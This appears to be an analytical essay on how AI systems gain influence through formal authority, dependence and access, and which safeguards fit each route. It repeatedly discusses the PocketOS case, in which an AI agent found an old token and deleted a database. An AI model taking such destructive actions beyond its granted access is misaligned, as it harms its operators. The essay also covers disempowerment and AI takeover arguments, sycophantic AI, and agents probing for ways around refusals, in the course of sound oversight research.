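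Access accumulates when people connect systems and leave old credentials in place. Suppose a company creates five credentials a month and removes 2% of the existing ones each month. The total keeps rising until removals match additions, at 5 / 0.02 = 250 credentials. After the first year the company has only about 54, so an audit then would give little idea of the eventual total.

An agent's access can jump even when the company's credentials stay the same. The PocketOS token, for example, existed before the agent found it. Access can also follow a formal schedule. Under Utah's agreement, Doctronic's system would become able to send prescriptions straight to pharmacies on the day the state approved the move to phase two.

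### How one route leads to another

Growth along one route can give people a reason or an opportunity to extend another. The cases document some of these effects, but others are only planned or are reasonable guesses.

| Conversion | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement leads to less human review | Anthropic made an automated check the default in its coding agent, citing users who approved 97% of requests | Documented |
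| High agreement leads to formal authority | Utah's acne pilot requires 95% agreement before it can leave its first stage | Written into an agreement, not yet carried out |
| Trust leads to wider permissions | Experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without approval | Partly documented: convenience may explain it |
| Established practice becomes a rule | The software company allowed AI approvals after human review had thinned | Sequence documented, motive unknown |
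| Integration leads to dependence | Developers built Maven workflows around Claude, which then took months to remove | Partly documented: security approvals may also have caused delay |
| Formal authority leads to access | Utah's phase two | Planned |
| Formal authority leads to dependence | In Athey and colleagues' model, employees investigate less when the AI decides | Plausible, with no case that shows it |

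An agreement threshold can reward poor checking. Suppose an AI is right in 93% of cases. If physicians accept all its correct recommendations and catch four-fifths of its errors, they will agree with it 94.4% of the time, and the AI will fail a 95% test. It will pass if they check nothing, because they will then agree with it every time. Utah's acne pilot also requires that the system never miss a reason to stop, but that condition also depends on somebody noticing the misses.

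Anthropic argued for reducing human review on different grounds, citing evidence that people approved dangerous commands as well as safe ones. High agreement with the AI can therefore support removing reviewers either because the AI rarely makes mistakes or because the reviewers don't catch them. If reviewers are missing mistakes, a company could also try to improve the review, for instance by asking people to approve plans instead of single actions.

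Practice can also lead to a rule that restricts a system. The EU's highest court treated SCHUFA's scores as decisions because lenders relied on them, and this gave consumers rights against the agency. In Utah, by contrast, Doctronic argued for formal authority by pointing out that doctors already often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient.

An official title may lead people to depend on an AI system before it has proved reliable. Yasseri and colleagues note that people readily infer competence and authority from a machine's name, voice or avatar. Albanian officials might therefore defer more to Diella, a "minister" with a face, than to the same software under a plain name, although nobody has tested this.

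### Gradual disempowerment

The conversions described so far take place within one organisation or market. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that similar shifts could reinforce one another across society until people permanently lost their influence over it, without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work, which Kulveit and colleagues consider the more important constraint. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and are often less responsive to their citizens.

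If AI did most of the work, that constraint would weaken. Companies and countries that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that did not. People would also have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to replace, so human ability could decline before the AI was good enough to take over.

People could lose influence even as their incomes rise. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income. If the economy grew tenfold while their share fell to 10%, their total income would rise by about two thirds, but all other income would grow to more than 20 times its current level. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

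According to the paper, relying on the state to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens then need the government for their living, while the government no longer needs their taxes. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

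Formal authority might not change. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what existing law meant. This would be de facto dependence at the scale of a country. The paper supports this claim with historical comparisons and an account of incentives, but does not measure how strongly a shift in one part of society causes a shift in another.

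*Objections to the argument*

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, a critic accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Humans would still own the companies that AI ran, so they would receive the profits, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned themselves. The few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies would want to protect their own positions and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of threats. The critic therefore expects either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a takeover by AI with harmful aims, and guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either.

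Ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a state would remain responsive. Supporters of their argument have also compared future leaders to the British monarch, in whose name officials still act. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war and the threat of revolt, so the monarchy is a poor example of a gradual, peaceful loss of power. Whether power passes to machines or to a few owners may matter less to most citizens than it seems, since they lose their influence either way.

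The critic also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI were wiser and served people's interests. He finds the original argument most convincing for AI that is only moderately misaligned. Companies might then profit from products that flatter users and play down long-term risks, and people might adopt beliefs that excuse this. He suspects this halfway state wouldn't last, because very capable AI would either help solve the remaining problems or deliberately prevent people from solving them.

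Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a trend may reverse or end in open conflict. There is plenty of resistance in the cases. Utah's medical board demanded Doctronic's suspension, OQ took her complaint about SCHUFA to court, and Railway changed its deletion rules after PocketOS.

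Much of this resistance was a response to something visible, such as a signed agreement, a refused loan or a missing database. No similar protest is on record against the fall in human code review, which harmed nobody in particular. Resistance may therefore restrain formal authority and access better than it restrains dependence. The sample is biased, though, because journalists and courts seldom hear about changes that nobody contests.

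*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers whether institutions would protect people from AI that no longer needed them. In its model, such protection is enough only while

AI's dependence on humans + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources humans need

Suppose these are 5%, 10% and 12% of all resources. The left side is 15%, so the condition holds. If AI stops depending on humans, the left side drops to 10% and the condition fails, even though fighting would use up as many resources as before. The paper concedes that laws would still protect people if they remained binding after people lost this leverage. The main disagreement is over whether any law could remain binding then.

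None of the cases comes close to the permanent loss of influence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, which people can no longer realistically reverse. The Defense Department, for example, replaced Claude with models from other suppliers, and the only obstacles were time and effort.

### Whether the three routes are one

A sceptic might say there is only one route, because dependence is real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense and no system can affect anything without access. On this view, the useful question is always who controls the outcome.

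Real authority covers only part of dependence. An office that checks everything a model produces keeps control of its decisions, but it still depends on the model if replacing it would take months. A system can also control an outcome without anyone depending on it. The PocketOS agent determined what happened to the database, although nobody was relying on its judgement.

Every effect requires access, but the access may be a person's rather than the AI system's. A bank employee can enter a loan refusal because of a SCHUFA score, even though SCHUFA cannot change the bank's records. Restricting SCHUFA's computer permissions would not have helped OQ, whereas a narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database.

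*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how an AI system that can only give advice can in effect gain the use of its user's access as the user stops second-guessing it. If a user follows 10% of its suggestions without checking at first and 90% a year later, a harmful suggestion becomes nine times as likely to take effect unchecked, although the software's permissions haven't changed. A safety test at launch would miss this increase.

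Formal authority is harder to separate from the other routes on present evidence. Utah has granted a right that the AI doesn't yet exercise alone, and SKAI's vote isn't known to have affected an outcome. Both cases show that an organisation can grant authority without depending on a system or giving it much access, but not how much harm authority alone could do.

### A sharp threshold or a critical period

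The argument about a "first critical try" assumes a point after which one failure is fatal, but gradual disempowerment has no obvious point of this kind. A slow change in one of the three routes may still create the conditions for a sudden failure through another.

Suppose a system starts making the same serious mistake in every case. Reviewers look at a random share *r* of cases and recognise the mistake as soon as they see it. On average, the number of faulty cases up to and including the first one they review is 1/*r*.

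| Share of cases reviewed | Average number of faulty cases before somebody notices |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |
| 1% | 100 |

The number includes the case in which they notice the fault. Halving review from 100% to 50% adds one faulty case, while halving it from 10% to 5% adds ten. The danger therefore rises slowly at first and then steeply as review declines. The formula has no threshold, but one appears if the harm becomes irreversible after a certain number of cases. An organisation that could survive 15 faulty cases would pass that threshold somewhere between 10% and 5% review, probably without noticing.

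Access can make an AI system critical within a second, for example when an agent finds a powerful credential. How much harm follows depends on the backups and human skills that people have maintained or neglected over the years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in a similar way, as smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

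Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right, since there may be a sharp threshold in what a system could do if it tried and a gradual change in how well people could recover. The cases can't show whether that threshold exists, because none involves a system capable of resisting its own removal.

The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that gradual change would give people time to learn and respond. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that "gradual" could still mean only a few years. People would also have to notice the change, which is hardest when a system becomes critical through de facto dependence.

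### Scoring the gap between documented and practised authority

Shariff's proposed authority-gap score, the DNA-Coefficient, might reveal such a change. A score of 0 means that the people with documented authority are the ones who decide in practice. A higher score means a larger gap, and a separate label gives its direction.

In Shariff's invented example, a company's policy says that a regional director must approve discounts above 10%, but sales staff still take these requests to her predecessor, whose new job has no authority over prices. Emails, decision logs, staff interviews and a map of who contacts whom would reveal this. A sample record in the paper gives the gap between policy and practice a score of 0.52. Shariff would require people from the business, technical and governance sides to each confirm a score before anyone used it.

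He has not tested the method and gives no formula for combining the three sources, so two careful teams could score the same company very differently. Suppose the estimated gap is 0.2 from the logs, 0.5 from the contact map and 0.8 from the interviews. With equal weights the score is 0.50. If the logs count for 60% and the others for 20% each, it is 0.38, and if the interviews count for 60% instead, it is 0.62.

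The method is also better at detecting human influence than AI influence. A former director who still makes decisions leaves emails that show it. But when a nurse confirms the computer's suggestion without reading the patient's notes, the log records her as the person who decided, as the policy requires. Interviews might reveal that she wasn't checking, but only if she realised it and was willing to admit it.

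A low score could also be misleading. If a company formally lets AI approve code that people had already stopped reading, the gap between its documents and its practice closes, but the code is no safer and the company may have become more dependent on the AI. The score measures how accurately an organisation describes itself, which is useful to an auditor, but it does not measure criticality.

Other proposals from 2026 define the gap differently. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) compares the reasons and uncertainties that matter to a decision with those that the person approving it can find, understand and challenge. This definition fits the nurse better, but it is also a proposed concept, not an established measure. *Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (2026) scores the action finally chosen against the AI proposal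 that somebody declined. It finds that either can score higher, but it tests this in only one imaging task, whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. A doctor who accepted every proposal would presumably show no gap.

Shariff plans a pilot covering one decision right in one organisation, and would ask the people there whether they recognise the result as accurate. A harder test would have two teams score several hospital departments independently, then plant known errors in the AI's advice. If staff in the high-scoring departments accepted no more of those errors than staff elsewhere, the score would be a poor guide to dependence on AI.

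## Which safeguards work on which route

A safeguard has to act on whatever makes a system critical. An AI that loses its formal authority to decide can still act if its password works. Limiting what that password gives access to doesn't address dependence, such as when an employee has stopped reading the AI-prepared documents she signs.

| Route | Safeguards | Main costs | Evidence that they work |
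|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Written limits, staged review, revocation | Reviewers' time, slower service | Reviews reveal a rise in errors quickly, and work continues after a suspension |
| De facto dependence | Planted errors, practice without the AI, retained staff | Staff time, and the AI's help during practice | Staff reject known errors and cope with the AI off |
| Operational access | Narrow credentials, expiry dates, reversible actions | Engineering time, interrupted jobs, storage | The computer refuses forbidden commands, and staff can restore what an agent deletes |

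### Limits, review and revocation

A regulator can limit an AI's authority in writing, as Utah did with its list of drugs, but knowing when to withdraw that authority is harder. Suppose a system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review a random 10%, recognising every harmful error they see. The error rate is normally 1%, and the state suspends the system after any month in which reviewers find four or more errors. This rule would cause a false alarm about once in 54 months. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the rule would have a 74% chance of catching it in the first month. On average, about 67 patients would receive a harmful renewal before the suspension.

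At three minutes a file, these reviews would take five hours a month. Reviewing every renewal would find errors sooner but would take 50 hours.

Revocation also works only if people can do without the system. A state may hesitate to suspend an AI when that would leave thousands of patients without medicine, even if the contract allows it. A one-day rehearsal of the suspension would show how much of the work could continue.

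### Practice and retained staff

Planting errors in an AI's advice tests whether people check it, but they also need practice without the AI to keep their skills. If the AI is good, that practice means worse care for some patients. Suppose doctors find growths in 28% of examinations with the AI and 25% without it, and they work without it one day in ten. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 would be examined without the AI, and doctors would miss growths in about three of them that they would have found with it. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how much skill doctors would otherwise lose, and the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on this.

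A hospital that keeps enough staff to sort patients by hand pays for capacity it seldom needs, so managers may be tempted to cut those staff. A good way to test whether staff can sort patients without the AI is to hide its output from them on a busy night, while a supervisor monitors the output and steps in if a patient is in danger. The hospital could compare waiting times and mistakes with those on other nights. A second vendor is no substitute for keeping these staff, because it does not preserve their skills.

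### Narrow credentials and reversible actions

Narrowing credentials takes staff time and will stop a job if it removes a permission the job needs. Checking 250 credentials every quarter, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours a year. Automatic expiry would save much of that time but interrupt any job whose owner forgot to renew its credential.

A company can test these limits by using the agent's credentials to send forbidden commands to a copy of the live system. It can also leave a decoy credential among the agent's files that grants no access and raises an alarm when used. If the agent tried the decoy, the company would learn that it looks for ways around a refusal.

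A recovery window, like the 48 hours Railway now gives all customers who delete a volume, uses storage and delays deletions that people want. Staff can test it by deleting a sample database and restoring it.

### Using a safeguard on the wrong route

Each group of safeguards does much less in a case with a different cause.

| Safeguards | Doctronic's renewals | A bank that follows credit scores | The PocketOS deletion |
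|---|---|---|---|
| Staged review and revocation | Limit what the AI may decide and when | Little effect if a bank employee already has the final say | No effect, because nobody had granted the agent a right to delete |
| Planted errors and practice | Show whether physicians really check | Show whether loan officers notice a wrong score | No effect, because nobody was relying on the agent |
| Narrow credentials | Can block unlisted drugs, but not a bad renewal of a listed one | No effect, because the score needs no access to the bank's systems | Prevent the deletion |

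Even if PocketOS had copied Utah's staged review, it probably would not have revealed the danger, because the agent could have completed 250 supervised tasks in the staging environment without encountering the credential problem that led it to the token.

Some safeguards work on more than one route. A legal limit can reach de facto dependence if courts examine what people do in practice, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it applied Article 22 to SCHUFA's scores. Reversibility can help on every route because it limits the harm from an error, however the system gained its influence. A pharmacy could hold each prescription the AI renewed for a day while a physician checked it, and an insurer could keep paying for nursing care until a patient's appeal was over. The hold would delay some medicine, and the insurer would sometimes pay for care the patient didn't need.

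### The human reviewer

Organisations often rely on a single safeguard, a human reviewer, for all three routes. The reviewer is supposed to have formal authority to decide, catch the AI's mistakes and stop dangerous actions. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

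An effective reviewer needs enough time, information from sources other than the AI, freedom to disagree, and a chance to act before the harm is done. Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked the time, Doctronic's physicians lacked independent information, UnitedHealth's staff allegedly lacked the freedom to disagree, and nobody had a chance to stop the PocketOS agent.

Asking a reviewer for more approvals can make their reviews worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned of this in an August 2026 post, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026). According to a Japanese news report, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post compares frequent approval requests to repeated login prompts, which people learn to accept by reflex. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and software stops the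 agent if it goes outside that range. This fits Anthropic's finding that users rejected far more plans than individual requests. But a plan that permitted "fix the credential problem" could still have allowed the PocketOS deletion, so a flight plan has to list permitted operations, not just goals.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used for credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage. Under Article 14, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

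In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including the three above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A right to override matters when a system would otherwise make the final decision, and a halt button matters when the system can act. Neither makes a reviewer use her judgement, so preventing dependence relies mostly on awareness. The evidence that awareness is enough is weak, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

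Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the way the Act divides responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 places its duties mainly on the supplier, who can change the screen a nurse sees but not the number of patients she handles. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That helps, but a competent nurse with forty patients waiting may still confirm a category without checking it.

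For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The benefit of a second check depends on the two people judging separately. If each independently accepted 30% of wrong identifications, both would accept 9%, but if the second person simply trusted the first, the figure would stay at 30%.

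Article 14 doesn't set a limit on how often people may accept wrong advice from an AI system, or require anyone to measure how often they do, though a regulator could ask organisations for the results of tests in which errors are planted in the advice.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful". The paper concludes that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require.

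Green argues that such policies can be harmful as well as ineffective. A government may win permission to use a doubtful algorithm by promising that an official will check it. If the official can't check it, the promise reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without making it safer, and the official may take the blame for its errors.

His alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. Before launching the pilot, Utah would have had to consult the medical board, which instead found out afterwards, and test whether physicians catch planted errors.

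Human review has uses besides catching errors. A reviewer can listen to someone whose circumstances the algorithm didn't consider, and explain a refusal to them. An institution that approves a system once can't do that. Its approval may also go out of date when the supplier changes the software, and public review can become as much of a formality as individual review. These are good reasons to keep reviewers, but not to assume that they catch errors. Green's proposal allows human oversight if an agency has evidence that it works.

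The larger gap in his proposal is that it covers only governments. A bank or software company doesn't need a public vote to adopt an AI tool, so a regulator would have to demand the evidence instead.

### California's ban on firing by AI alone

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", after vetoing a broader version in 2025. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

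An employer that relies "primarily" on an automated decision system (ADS) must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use either "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews. The text therefore allows them to check the system using only its own data.

*SB 947* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions a company whose van cameras wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose such a system records 14 cases of hard braking and recommends dismissing the driver. The reviewer opens the log, counts 14 and confirms the decision. Her count had to match because the system calculated its recommendation from the same log. If she watched the videos or spoke to the driver, she might learn that other cars had caused most of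 the braking. The law permits these checks but doesn't clearly require them.

TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* overstates the final text by reporting that reviewers must provide their own evidence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's June version required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". Those words do not appear in the law Newsom signed.

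The law still gives workers some protection. An employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. This gives employers a reason to keep records of their reviews. A court might also decide that repeating the system's figures doesn't count as corroboration.

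Much depends on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. Legislators also removed a provision letting workers sue for damages under the law, as successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. That leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can order other remedies.

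An employer can therefore comply with a limit on formal authority while depending on the system as much as before. A stronger rule would require the reviewer to examine at least one relevant source that the system had not used and to record what she found. This would take longer, and business groups already objected to the bill's compliance costs. Planted errors would show the Labor Commissioner whether reviewers were really checking.

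### Adjusting authority as evidence accumulates

Utah's pilot increases an AI's authority in a few large steps. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, by Matthew Dixon, proposes adjusting it continuously instead. An organisation would combine the AI's recommendation with one from an established process it has already validated:

final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × established recommendation

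The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows the AI completely. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the established process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the organisation puts in 45%. The organisation raises or lowers α as it learns more about the AI's reliability and the risk of being wrong. The AI's stated confidence also affects α, but its record counts for more, so the AI can't gain authority just by sounding certain.

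Dixon tested this method in simulations and on historical market data, against five simpler ways of setting the weight. It scored best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI's quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the established process did better. The score measured how well each method met the paper's own governance goals, and the tests did not involve staff in a working organisation.

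Investment is an unusually suitable use because a fund can partly follow a recommendation. Decisions such as whether to delete a database or dismiss a driver are all-or-nothing, so an organisation could instead adjust the share of cases in which the AI acts without prior review.

Markets also reveal losses whether or not a fund manager is watching, but an organisation may learn of other mistakes only if reviewers notice them. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch one error in five. The records would show an error rate of 1%, so an adaptive rule, like Utah's agreement threshold, could reward poor checking. The organisation would have to plant errors to estimate how many its reviewers miss, then correct the recorded rate before changing α.

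### Standards for agent identity

NIST's current work on agents mostly concerns access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026 draft) proposed demonstrating how companies could apply existing security standards to agents. One of these, OAuth, governs how systems issue access tokens and what each token permits. Another, SPIFFE, gives a running program its own cryptographic identity, so a server can tell an agent from the employee it works for.

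The draft asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, NIST followed with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It should not be able to alter the record of its actions, and people should become involved when the stakes rise.

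NIST (2026) had also finalised guidelines in September on keeping tokens away from attackers. PocketOS had a slightly different problem, because its own agent obtained the token. @IT describes a technique called DPoP, which makes a stolen token harder to use by tying it to a secret key held by the program it was issued to. DPoP might have stopped the PocketOS agent if the key had been out of its reach, but not if the key had been stored in the same folder as the token.

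These standards would do little about dependence. An agent with its own identity, a narrowly scoped token and a perfect log could still give a doctor wrong advice, and she could still accept it. Afterwards, the log would show investigators what the agent recommended and when she approved it.

Biometric Update reports that NIST's demonstrations are still to come, and that existing technology does not yet fully meet all ten principles. NIST could recreate the PocketOS accident as one of its tests by giving several agents a routine task in a copy of the company's setup, leaving the old token in an unrelated file, and counting how often the database survives with each protection switched on.
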